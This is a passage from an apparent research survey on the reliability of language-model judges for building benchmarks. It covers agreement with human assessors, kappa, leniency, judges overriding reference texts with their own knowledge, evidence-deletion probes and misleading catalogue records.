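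A high rank correlation is therefore weak evidence that a judge will make a good filter, though studies of automatic judges often report it first. For example, *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) validates a judge by rank correlation and cites the TREC 2024 result of about 0.8 for comparison.

### When the assessor sees the model's label

The rise in agreement from 56% to 72% has two possible explanations. Seeing "full support" may send an assessor back to the passage to find a sentence they had missed, which would improve the grades. Or the assessor may tend to accept whatever grade is shown, an effect psychologists call anchoring, which would only move the grades closer to GPT-4o's. The study's design can't distinguish between these explanations. The study also used different topics in the two conditions, so some of the rise may reflect easier pairs.

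The pattern of disagreements counts slightly against the first explanation. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors working from scratch sometimes overlooked a supporting statement and answered "no support" where "full support" was right. If seeing GPT-4o's label had prompted assessors to look again, they should have answered "no support" less often on pairs that GPT-4o graded "full support". Such disagreements were slightly more common, at 6.3% of pairs compared with 5.9% when assessors worked from scratch. Most of the increase in agreement came from pairs that GPT-4o had graded "partial support", where the right answer is often debatable and it is easy to go along with the label.

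Agreement on single pairs was higher when assessors could see the label, but tau between the two rankings of systems was lower, perhaps because averages over 14 topics are noisier than averages over 22.

To separate the explanations, an experimenter could give the same pairs to several groups of assessors, showing one group the model's label, another no label and a third a deliberately wrong label. If the third group's grades got worse, its assessors would be deferring to the label. Until somebody runs such a test on support, it is safer in an audit to hide the judge's verdict from the reviewers. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers also kept language models out of the collection of human labels for short reports, specifically to avoid bias.

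### Who was right when they disagreed

Thakur and colleagues next took about 15 disagreements from each topic, 537 pairs in all, and had another person grade them from scratch. They also gave the pairs to Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, with the same prompt they had used for GPT-4o.

| Kappa on the disagreements | With GPT-4o | With the NIST assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Independent person, from-scratch topics | 0.29 | −0.03 |
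| Independent person, label-shown topics | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1, from-scratch topics | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Llama 3.1, label-shown topics | 0.46 | −0.06 |

On the from-scratch topics, the independent person's grade matched GPT-4o's 51% of the time, the assessor's 31% of the time, and neither 18% of the time. With the label shown, it matched GPT-4o's 52% of the time and the assessor's 37%. Thakur and colleagues conclude that model judges can be a reliable alternative to people for this task.

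These kappas cover only pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed, leaving out the 56% on which they agreed. A third rater who matches one of them on a pair must contradict the other, which raises one kappa and lowers the other. A kappa of −0.03 therefore doesn't mean that two people generally agree no better than chance about support. If the independent person had accepted every grade that GPT-4o and the assessor shared, that person would have agreed with the assessor on about 70% of all from-scratch pairs and with GPT-4o on about 78%. These are upper limits, since nobody checked the shared grades.

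The result also suggests that GPT-4o often gave the wrong grade. If the independent person was always right, and GPT-4o was right whenever it agreed with the assessor, then GPT-4o was wrong on 49% of the disagreements, or about 22% of all from-scratch pairs. The assessors were wrong on about 30% of all from-scratch pairs. These error rates are a reason to distrust both sets of labels, but they rest on the judgment of one person, who called half of the disputed sentences fully supported.

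Llama 3.1's agreement with GPT-4o adds little evidence that GPT-4o's grades were right. The two models received the same prompt and were trained on overlapping kinds of text, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues also found that errors are correlated across companies. Each model graded about half of the disputed pairs as partial, which the human assessors did not do. This alone would raise the kappa between the models, whether or not "partial" was the right answer.

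Thakur and colleagues also examined examples of the errors. GPT-4o sometimes confused terms with similar meanings, such as police and security specialists. It could also miss a claim at the end of a sentence and grade the whole sentence as fully supported, or give partial support to a sentence that only shared the passage's theme. The assessors' errors came mostly from careless reading. One assessor answered "no support" for a sentence saying that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave exactly those ages. Assessors also occasionally gave full support when the passage contained nothing relevant. In one such case, the sentence was about Harry Styles, whom the quoted passage didn't mention. Thakur and colleagues suspect that the assessors were relying on what they already knew, much as a model can rely on its parametric knowledge.

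Some of the corrections are open to dispute. One sentence says that "some partners" reportedly took advantage of Swift's naivety, but the passage reports this about only one partner. Thakur and colleagues count GPT-4o's grade of partial support as a mistake, though a strict reader could easily agree with it.

Human error limits how accurate any judge can appear. If a flawless judge checks 1,000 items, 900 of them sound, and the human reviewers overlook the supporting sentence in 5% of the sound items, the judge appears to have made 45 false acceptances. Its error rate among kept items then appears to be 5% when it is really zero. Errors from prior knowledge can instead make a judge appear more accurate than it is. When a reviewer and a judge both use prior knowledge to pass a true but unsupported answer, the item appears in the two-by-two table as sound and correctly kept.

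Lawrie and colleagues met this limit in RAGTIME, which asked systems to write reports from news stories in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Assessors decided whether each cited story fully supported its sentence. A dispatch error left 7,961 of 25,032 sentence-story pairs without a human verdict, so the organisers used GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to judge them. On a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that people had already judged, the model's precision was 0.815 and its recall 0.814. If half of the sample was supported, its false-acceptance rate was about 18% and its kappa about 0.63. Lawrie and colleagues say that this is similar to the agreement they found when they manually checked a small sample of the assessors' work. A better model might not have scored much higher against those labels.

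### Leniency

On the from-scratch topics, GPT-4o gave a higher grade than the assessors for 30.8% of all pairs and a lower grade for 13.2%. Some of this gap may be due to the assessors' strictness, since they often overlooked supporting statements.

*Judging the Judges* found leniency in a cleaner setting, where three people grading the same trivia answers agreed almost perfectly. It assumes that a judge gives the right verdict with probability P_c and otherwise marks the answer correct with probability P₊. A judge that guessed evenly in those other cases would have a P₊ of 0.5, so a higher value indicates leniency. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B both had a P_c of 0.87, but P₊ was 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.90 for Llama 3 70B. Multiplying 1 − P_c by P₊ gives the implied false-acceptance rate, which was about 9% for GPT-4 Turbo, 12% for Llama 3 70B and 34% for the older Llama 2 70B. JudgeLM 7B,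 a small model trained for judging, was not lenient, with a P₊ of only 0.19.

The leniency was mostly toward incomplete answers. In *Judging the Judges*, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of underspecified answers, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gave "Edward" and "Mary" without their numbers. Support checks face a similar difficulty when a text backs most of an answer but not all of it. Still, the judges that agreed best with people made more false rejections than false acceptances in total. This can happen even with a lenient judge if most of the answers are correct, because the judge then sees many more good answers it could reject than bad ones it could accept.

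Later TREC results show the same tendency with newer models. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) repeated the support comparison on 17 longer questions, using OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B as the judge. Its ranking of the systems again closely followed the assessors' ranking, and the scores for individual questions were again scattered. But when uncited sentences counted against a system, GPT-OSS gave every system a higher score than the assessors did.

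The size of this bonus varied between systems. One system's score rose from 0.48 to 0.79, while another's rose only from 0.54 to 0.60, so the system the assessors had placed ahead was well behind under GPT-OSS. A bias that depends on how a system writes does not cancel out in a ranking. In a benchmark, it could favour items written in a style that the judge tends to rate as supported.

RAGTIME's organisers also tested a fully automatic evaluation based on Llama 3 70B. It rated 97% of one system's sentences as supported, compared with 48% under the mostly human labels. The two methods' rankings of systems by support had a tau of 0.66, clearly lower than in the 2024 study. GPT-5 Mini, by contrast, accepted about as many pairs in its validation sample as people did, so leniency depends on the model and the prompt.

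### The same model on an easier task

GPT-4o's kappa of 0.33 partly reflects how hard the TREC task is. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers, each also scored by three trained annotators. Judges and annotators compared each answer with a reference answer and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1. Kappa averaged 0.80 between pairs of annotators and 0.73 between GPT-4o and the annotators.

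The model is nominally the same as in the TREC study, so its general ability can't explain the large difference in agreement. Grading is the easier task, and the annotators in *Judge's Verdict* had also passed a 350-task pilot with quality control, so their labels probably contained fewer mistakes. A kappa from a grading study is therefore likely to overestimate the kappa for a support check.

*Judge's Verdict* also uses a hypothetical judge to show how correlation can differ from agreement. The judge scores every answer about 0.3 points too low, and its correlation with human scores is 0.95 but its kappa is only 0.45. Of the 54 real judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human scores, but only 27 of them agreed with the annotators at least about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. GPT-4o was one of the nine that had a high enough correlation but did not reach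 that level of agreement.

Four judges agreed with the annotators more closely than the annotators typically agreed with each other. Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues leave open whether such judges are more reliable than a single person or ignore subtleties on which people reasonably differ. A later chat version of GPT-5 had a kappa of 0.72, slightly below GPT-4o's, but it is unclear from kappa alone whether it made more mistakes or corrected the annotators' mistakes.

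### Kappa when nearly every item is sound

Kappas from different datasets are also hard to compare because kappa drops when nearly all the items are sound, as with *SciToT*. In the from-scratch results, GPT-4o accepted 75% of sound items and 27% of unsound ones, counting only full support as a pass. The table applies these rates to pools of different quality. The first row is the TREC pool and the others are hypothetical.

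| Sound items in the pool | Raw agreement | Kappa | Error rate among kept items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 74% | 0.47 | 34% |
| 80% | 74% | 0.37 | 8% |
| 95% | 74% | 0.15 | 2% |
| 99% | 74% | 0.04 | 0.4% |

The first kappa is higher than 0.33 because it uses two grades instead of three. The judge is equally good in every row, and raw agreement hardly changes. Kappa falls almost to zero because, when 99% of items are sound, a judge that passed the same number of items at random would agree with people nearly as often. A kappa of 0.15 on a carefully written dataset therefore doesn't mean that the judge is useless or that the dataset is bad. To evaluate the judge, a builder needs the two acceptance rates. In the last row, a random sample of 500 items would contain about five unsound ones, too few to estimate the false-acceptance rate, so the builder would need to add more unsound items deliberately.

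Similar raw agreement can come with different kappas. In the TREC 2025 track, two automatic entries that graded passages for relevance, not support, matched the assessors 34% and 32% of the time, but their kappas were 0.21 and 0.00.

### Objections to replacing assessors

The sharpest published objection to replacing human assessors with a language model concerns relevance, but much of it also applies to support. Several of the TREC organisers had compared assessors with Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to grade how relevant a passage is to a question. They found a tau of 0.89 between the two resulting rankings of 75 systems and concluded that the tool could replace manual grading. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, replied that weak systems inflate this figure, since any judge can tell a bad system from a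 good one. Researchers mostly want to compare the top systems with each other, and among the top 20, tau was only 0.51, so the two rankings ordered about 24% of the pairs differently. Some of that disagreement is noise, because the manual grades covered only 27 questions.

Clarke and Dietz also argue that a judge stops being a fair test once systems are built around it. Clarke's team entered a system in the 2024 track that used GPT-4o's relevance grades to order its results. It came 5th under automatic grading and 28th under manual grading. In a simulation, Clarke and Dietz then let every system reorder its results using Umbrela's grades. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 under Umbrela's grades, but only between 0.68 and 0.72 under the assessors' grades.

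Benchmark builders create the same problem when they let a model rewrite a rejected item until the judge accepts it. Suppose each unsound version has a 27% chance of passing, as in the TREC data, and the writing model never fixes the fault. If the judge's errors are independent across versions, an item with three attempts has about a 60% chance of passing. Counting only the final verdicts would hide this, so a builder who allows rewrites should record every attempt and audit the rewritten items separately.

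Organisers have responded to such objections in different ways. In a 2025 contest described in *SIGIR 2025* (2025), a strong model scored all the entries for correctness and faithfulness to their sources, and independent annotators then checked leading entries by hand. Clarke and Dietz found automatic rankings least reliable for such entries. Another track replaced planned human labelling with a model's comparisons. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models Track* (2026), the organisers had planned for NIST assessors to label the models' answers, but NIST instead wrote reference answers for 37 of the 50 questions and had GPT-5 compare every model's response with them.

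In 2026, TREC added Auto-Judge, a track on model judges. Participants score the systems from other tracks, and the organisers compare model judges with manual labelling to find out where the models are vulnerable. Participants must submit a leaderboard of systems. They can also submit grades for single items, and benchmark builders would learn more from these.

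## When the judge already believes an answer: the swapped-reference experiments

Some of the TREC assessors rated sentences as fully supported when their passages did not back them, apparently because the assessors already knew the facts. A language model is trained on far more text than any assessor has read, so it could make this mistake more often. *Judging Against the Reference*, a January 2026 study by researchers at Seoul National University and LG AI Research, tested 13 model judges on material that contradicted their parametric knowledge, though the judges were grading answers rather than checking support.

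### Four pairings for each question

The researchers took 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (Google searches), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science questions), and 452 from FreshQA. They replaced each reference answer with a wrong one. A random swap used an answer of the same type, such as a person or a number, from another question in the same dataset. For the question of who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, the original reference is Gianluigi Buffon and the random swap is Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a mistake that a person might make, in this case Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper.

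Next, GPT-4o wrote two full-sentence answers to each question, one matching the original reference and one matching the swapped reference. Combining the two references with the two answers gives four pairings.

| Reference | Answer to grade | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Correct |
| Buffon | Joyce John II | Incorrect |
| Joyce John II | Joyce John II | Correct |
| Joyce John II | Buffon | Incorrect |

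Accuracy under the original reference is averaged over the first two rows, and accuracy under the swapped reference over the last two. The gap between the two measures how much the swap lowers the judge's accuracy. Someone who had never heard of football could judge all four rows correctly by comparing names. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50% under either reference. A judge that ignored the reference and relied on its own correct knowledge would score 100% under the original and 0% under the swap.

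### Results on science questions

For most judges, random swaps on SciQ caused the largest losses. The last two columns of the table give the error rates under the swapped reference.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Rejects the matching answer | Accepts the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 86.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 52.9% | 76.9% |
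| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 81.7% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 98.3% | 58.3% | 7.3% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 85.3% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% | 5.6% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 1.2% | 8.2% |

(For the thinking version of Qwen-3-30B, the two error rates imply an accuracy of 84.5%, slightly below the published 85.2%.)

GPT-4o scored 49.8%, about what guessing would give, because it rejected nearly every answer. Qwen-2.5-72B scored even lower than a judge that rejects everything would, because it accepted the original answer 76.9% of the time when the reference gave a different one. With the original reference in place, the same model accepted the mismatched answer, which was false, only 14.5% of the time, so its errors did not come from general leniency.

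The judges lost fewer points when the swapped answer was plausible. On SciQ, GPT-4o lost 22.0 points instead of 48.7, and the open model Llama-3.3-70B lost 13.2 instead of 59.8. These smaller losses are probably the better guide for benchmark builders, since a wrong gold answer in a real dataset is more likely to be plausible, like Jens Lehmann, than implausible, like Joyce John II.

### Does a more capable judge avoid the problem?

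The researchers conclude that greater model capacity does not fix the fault. This holds when capacity means the number of parameters and the models answer straight away. On NQ-Open, Qwen-2.5 lost 23.7 points with 7 billion parameters, 30.4 with 32 billion and 24.2 with 72 billion.

Models trained to reason before they answer lost much less accuracy under random swaps. GPT-5 lost only 0.4 to 2.8 points across the four datasets. Qwen-3-30B lost 28.9 points on NQ-Open and 49.3 on SciQ, but its thinking version lost 7.2 and 13.8. Size also seems to help reasoning models, since the 30-billion-parameter thinking model lost less than the 4-billion one on all four datasets. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier. A strong reasoning model from late 2026 would probably lose little on this test, but the study has no results for one.

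The errors that remain in reasoning models are mostly wrong acceptances, which should worry a benchmark builder more than wrong rejections. With thinking on, Qwen-3-4B almost stopped rejecting answers that matched the swapped reference, but it accepted the original answer 76.0% of the time, up from 8.8%. Qwen-3-30B's rate of accepting the original answer also rose, from 16.1% to 25.4%. GPT-5 made few errors of either kind, but on SciQ it wrongly accepted about seven times as many answers as it wrongly rejected. Overall accuracy doesn't show this shift from wrong rejections to wrong acceptances.

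### Evidence that belief is the cause

A judge that could not follow the grading instructions should grade badly whatever the swapped reference is. The researchers tested this on questions where the judge's own answer differed from the dataset's, using the judge's answer as the swapped reference. For example, when asked for a word meaning the separation of church and state, GPT-4o answered "secularism", while the dataset's answer is "separationism". On NQ-Open, the gap in grading performance between original and swapped references almost disappeared, so the judges could apply a swapped reference when it matched their own answers.

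That result also shows that disagreement alone doesn't cause the errors. On these questions the original reference contradicts the judge's answer, so a judge that always rejected such references should have done worse with the original than with the swap, but it did about equally well with both. A likely explanation is that the judge is often unsure about questions it gets "wrong", and a weak belief doesn't interfere much.

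Two other comparisons fit this explanation. Every judge had a larger gap when the researchers replaced a person with a very famous one, such as Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man, than with an obscure one. A judge has enough information about Johnson to be confident that the reference is wrong. The gap was also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, because a model has less reason to be confident about the latter.

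GPT-4o's written reasoning gives more direct evidence. The researchers read 50 cases in which GPT-4o was right under the standard prompt but wrong when asked to reason first. In all 50, GPT-4o overrode the reference with outside knowledge. In one case, both the reference and the answer named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o wrote that the two matched but that the correct answer should be Shere Khan, and marked the answer incorrect.

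### Prompts that were meant to fix it

The researchers tried four prompting methods with GPT-4o. In the "direct" prompt, they warned the judge that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and told it to use only the reference. In the second method, they included worked examples with swapped references. In the third, they asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in the fourth, they took a majority vote over several such answers. The table shows how many points of accuracy GPT-4o lost with each method.

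| Dataset and swap | Standard | Direct | Worked examples | Reasoning first | Reasoning and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, random | 37.3 | 22.5 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 42.7 |
| SciQ, random | 48.7 | 34.1 | 49.2 | 66.2 | 65.4 |
| PopQA, random | 27.1 | 18.5 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| FreshQA, random | 32.8 | 21.5 | 28.4 | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| NQ-Open, plausible | 13.0 | 11.2 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| SciQ, plausible | 22.0 | 20.2 | 26.6 | 17.8 | 11.8 |
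| PopQA, plausible | 10.9 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| FreshQA, plausible | 8.4 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Only the direct prompt reduced the loss in every row, and it made little difference for plausible swaps. The worked examples had almost no effect. Asking for reasoning reduced the loss for plausible swaps but greatly increased it for random swaps on SciQ. The loss there was 66.2 points, so accuracy under the swap was at most 33.8%. For accuracy to be that low, GPT-4o must have accepted the original answer at least 32% of the time, compared with 14.5% under the standard prompt.

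Most support checks already include an instruction like the one in the direct prompt, such as "Using only the text". For a judge like GPT-4o, that instruction is worth including but is not enough. The study did not test the prompts on a reasoning model, so their effect there is unknown.

### From grading to support checks

A support check gives the judge a passage, which usually contains more information than a bare name and may look more credible. The judge may therefore be more likely to set aside its belief, so the percentages above shouldn't be read as error rates for support checks. Models also don't always stick to their beliefs. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) contrasts this study with others in which models shifted their verdicts towards cues in the prompt. Still, each of the two errors in the grading study has a counterpart in a support check.

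First, the judge may reject a well-supported answer because it conflicts with what the judge already believes. For example, if a page corrects a long-accepted fact and the gold answer is the corrected version, a judge that trusts the old version may fail the item. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sound items have answers that conflict with the judge's beliefs, and the judge rejects 86% of those (GPT-4o's rate on SciQ) and 5% of the rest. It then rejects about 9% of sound items overall, but keeps only 7 of those 50. The benchmark is left with mostly questions whose answers the judge already knew, so it will be too easy for similar models.

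A judge may favor its own belief over the reference text when an answer has recently changed, although the FreshQA results suggest that judges are fairly willing to accept new values for fast-changing facts. The risk is greater when the text contradicts something that seemed settled.

Interference from the judge's own knowledge can occasionally help a builder. If the gold answer is wrong and the page repeats the mistake, the judge may reject an item that a strict support check would pass. But the builder can't tell from the verdict whether the judge caught a mistake or rejected a correct answer that conflicted with what it believed. A separate check of whether the answer is true would catch the same mistake without discarding surprising answers.

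The second error is that the judge passes a true answer that isn't in the text. This false acceptance is hard to notice, even in an audit, because the gold answer is correct. It does little harm if the benchmark tests recall. But if the benchmark tests whether a model can find an answer in the supplied text, the item is impossible to answer as intended, and a model that correctly replies that the answer isn't there gets no credit.

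### Deleting the supporting sentence

The most direct way to test for the second error is to delete the sentence that supports an answer and see whether the verdict changes. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this for fact-checking in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. Their judge received a claim instead of a question and a gold answer. It had to say whether a set of sentences supported the claim, refuted it or gave too little information, and list the sentences it relied on. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this for four rounds.

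A judge that relied only on the text should switch to "too little information" once the evidence is removed. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each judge kept, based on how often it still gave the label that was right for the full text. FEVER contains general claims checked against Wikipedia, and SciFact contains scientific claims checked against paper abstracts.

| Judge | FEVER, after one deletion | FEVER, after four | SciFact, after one | SciFact, after four |
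|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 22% | 37% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25% | 2% | 24% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 33% | 5% | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 32% | 52% | 7% |

Deng and colleagues attribute the surviving verdicts to parametric knowledge, but some were probably legitimate. On FEVER, the judges cited only 65% to 70% of the sentences that human annotators marked as evidence, so the first deletion often left real evidence behind. This problem affects the figures after four deletions less. GPT-4o-mini kept 22% of its accuracy on FEVER, where a typical claim is that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, but only 1% on SciFact. We would expect this difference if the model was recalling familiar facts. But SciFact's abstracts are short, so four rounds of deletion may have left almost nothing to cite.

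These are small or older models, and a current frontier model may do much better. Training also matters. When Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B only on claims with their evidence present, its accuracy on FEVER rose from 83% to 96%, but it kept 89% of that accuracy after the first deletion. It had never seen an example in which the right response was to abstain. Adding a copy of each training example with the evidence removed, labeled "too little information," cut that share to about 1% with almost no loss of accuracy. A builder who trains a judge only on items whose references support the answer could easily get a model that is accurate on such items but still gives the same verdicts when the evidence is missing.

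McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) reported this effect earlier in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. They changed the supporting statement instead of deleting it. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. Three large models of the time were about twice as likely to classify an altered statement as implying the conclusion when they already judged the conclusion true. About 10% of the altered statements did imply the conclusion, so some of the verdicts that looked wrong were correct.

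Using an entailment model does not easily solve this problem. *Cited but Unused* (2026) replaced a value in every retrieved passage, so that an answer given from memory no longer matched the text. An entailment model could not distinguish such answers from ones based on the passages (0.532, where 0.5 is chance). It gave the answers from memory a higher average score, though only 35 of the answers tested with their cited passage came from memory.

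By contrast, the judge in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a study by the company Hosho, objected more when the evidence was missing instead of passing the answer from memory. The judge was asked to find errors in longer answers. It made 7.5 unfounded complaints per error-free answer with the true source, 12.4 with no source, and 20.9 with a source belonging to a different question. Removing the sentences closest to each claim also nearly tripled the unfounded complaints.

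The difference probably comes from the material and the instructions. A judge told to look for errors tends to report some, and it can't have learned most of the details in a long answer about, say, building costs. FEVER claims are closer to typical quiz questions, which a model can often answer from memory. Kumar and colleagues also found signs of belief on a short-answer dataset. Without any source, the judge objected to 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, but 54% when it also saw the question. They suspect that the question led the judge to form its own answer and compare the two, although the prompts also differed in wording. With the source supplied, the rate was 15%. A support check always includes the question, so the judge can still form its own answer, but supplying the text seems to remove much of that belief's influence.

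None of these experiments tested a 2026 frontier model on benchmark question–answer items with the supporting sentence deleted from the reference text. A builder who wants to know how well a particular judge does on such items has to measure it.

### A probe for benchmark builders

The measurement requires facts that the judge is likely to have learned in training. The lighthouse item would not work because Marrick Point is invented, so no model has learned an answer about it. Suppose the question is "In what year did Apollo 11 land on the Moon?" and the text gives the landing date as 20 July 1969. The builder makes three altered copies.

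| Version | Text | Gold answer | Right verdict | What a wrong verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Landed in 1969 | 1969 | Pass | The judge is too strict or missed the sentence |
| Evidence removed | No landing date | 1969 | Fail | Belief or leniency filled the gap |
| Answer changed in both | Landed in 1971 | 1971 | Pass | Belief overrode the text |
| Answer changed in text only | Landed in 1971 | 1969 | Fail | Belief overrode the text |

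The last two rows match the swapped-reference pairings, except that a text replaces the reference answer. The builder should run all four versions with the same prompt as the real check, in separate conversations so that the judge can't compare them.

Deleting the sentence that states an answer may not remove all the evidence for it. In the Apollo example, if the page also said that the landing came eight years after President Kennedy's 1961 speech, that would still give the answer away. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022), people therefore checked whether the remaining text was still sufficient. If a question needs several facts, the builder should also try deleting just one of them. *InteGround* (2025) tests verifiers on incomplete sets of evidence as well as uninformative ones, and an incomplete set is closer to what a builder would meet in practice.

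To separate belief from leniency, the builder can ask the judge each question without any text and sort the items by whether it answers correctly. If the judge passes 20% of the evidence-removed items it answered correctly and 5% of the others, the 15-point difference is probably due to belief. A judge that passes 20% of both groups is just lenient. The builder can also replace the names throughout an item with unfamiliar ones, so that the judge has little to recall. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) uses a related method, replacing the names in a statement and combining the model's verdicts on the variants.

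A judge that fails everything would get a perfect score on the evidence-removed items, so the results mean little without the versions that should pass. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue for reporting two rates together: how often a verdict stays the same after a harmless edit, and how often it changes after an edit that matters. They tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered, a problem that testing only for consistency would have missed. Such testing would also have missed the problem in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which used health conversations. There, a judge reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs after researchers reversed the answer and kept the grading criterion the same.

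Testing 100 items can reveal a serious fault but can't rule out a small one. If the judge passes none of 100 items whose evidence was removed, its true pass rate on such items could still be about 3%. That pass rate also isn't the false-acceptance rate needed to calculate the errors among kept items, because naturally unsound items fail in other ways too. For example, the text may give the right kind of date for the wrong event. A clumsy edit can also be easier to spot than a natural fault.

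## When the judge is given a hint: tests with records and cues

Information that a builder adds to the prompt, such as a catalogue entry or a reviewer's note, can influence a judge's verdict, much as what the model learned in training can. It often helps, but if it is wrong or incomplete, the judge may follow it even when the texts in the prompt support a different verdict.

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel tested this on a task related to support checks. The judge reads an answer that cites a document and decides whether that document was still in force on the date in the question. The judge is checking the document's status, not whether it supports the answer, but in both tasks it must draw a conclusion from texts in the prompt.

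### Four matched answers

The documents are RFCs, the technical standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force. Shah and colleagues drew 48 replacements from the publisher's index of which RFC replaced which. For example, RFC 5321, a 2008 standard for sending email, replaced RFC 2821 from 2001. Each question asks which document specifies a given subject as of a certain date. The dates in this table are illustrative.

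| Item | What the answer cites | Right verdict | What a wrong verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | RFC 2821, for a question about 2010 | Object | The judge missed the replacement |
| Control | RFC 5321, for a question about 2010 | Pass | The judge objects to current documents |
| Date control | RFC 2821, for a question about 2005 | Pass | The judge objects to old documents without comparing dates |
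| Decoy | RFC 6810, which a newer RFC updated but did not replace | Pass | The judge objects whenever a newer document exists |

In a pilot, the date controls exposed a serious problem with the open model Qwen 2.5 32B. It caught 42 of the 48 faults, a rate similar to that of much stronger models, but it also objected to 43 of the 48 date controls.

Shah and colleagues gave the judge the titles, dates and abstracts of the older and newer documents. They removed any sentence in the abstracts stating that the newer document replaced the older one, so the judge usually had to infer it. They counted a fault as caught only if the judge gave replacement as its reason.

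### A record with gaps

In most conditions the judge also received one line from an amendment record giving the cited document's status. With the publisher's correct record, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 caught all 48 faults, and the open model Gemma 4 26B caught 47. A program that looked up each document in the record would also have caught all 48, so this result is weak evidence of how well the judges read the texts.

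Shah and colleagues then deleted a random half of the replacements from the record. For those 24 faults, the line now wrongly described the replaced document as "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
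| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. The same happened when Shah and colleagues deleted a different random half, although the two halves shared 12 replacements. In 75 of the 77 misses under the "in force" line, the judge passed the answer without raising any problem.

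The drop occurred even without a false statement. "No replacement recorded" is true of a record with gaps, but the judges caught few more faults with that wording than with a false one.

Trusting the record was reasonable enough, since nothing in the prompt suggested that it was incomplete. But a judge that follows the record adds little to it. With the incomplete record, Gemini caught 25 of the 48 faults and Gemma caught 23, while the lookup program would have caught 24.

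Labelling the line as an unverified note, or warning that the record might omit replacements, brought three of the four judges most or all of the way back to their text-only results. Claude, one of the three, had lost only eight catches, too few for its recovery to be statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The fourth judge, Gemma, recovered at most 5 of the 13 catches it had lost.

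The warning also brought back the false alarms. With the texts alone, GPT-5.5 objected to 8 of the 48 decoys, Gemini to 6 and Claude to 9. The "in force" line, which is correct for decoys, cut these to 0, 0 and 4, and the warning raised them again to 8, 6 and 7. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, since a judge that weighed one against the other for each item would have had no reason to object to more decoys after the warning.

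Shah and colleagues also gave the judges a way to report that the record and the texts disagreed. Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 faults, so it had probably detected many of the conflicts that it passed without comment when it lacked this option. The other three judges used it on three faults at most.

The size of the drop for any one judge is uncertain. In the pilot, with a different set of deletions, Claude still caught 10 of the 11 faults it had caught from the texts alone. The texts were also fairly easy to compare, because a new RFC often repeats the title and abstract of the one it replaces. When the titles differed, Gemma caught only 2 of 15 faults from the texts.

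### A false remark against the judge's own evidence

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that could gather their own evidence, which might seem to make them less likely to follow a hint. The judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as fixing a software bug or reorganising files. They could run code, query databases and open files. Separate checking programs determined the correct verdicts.

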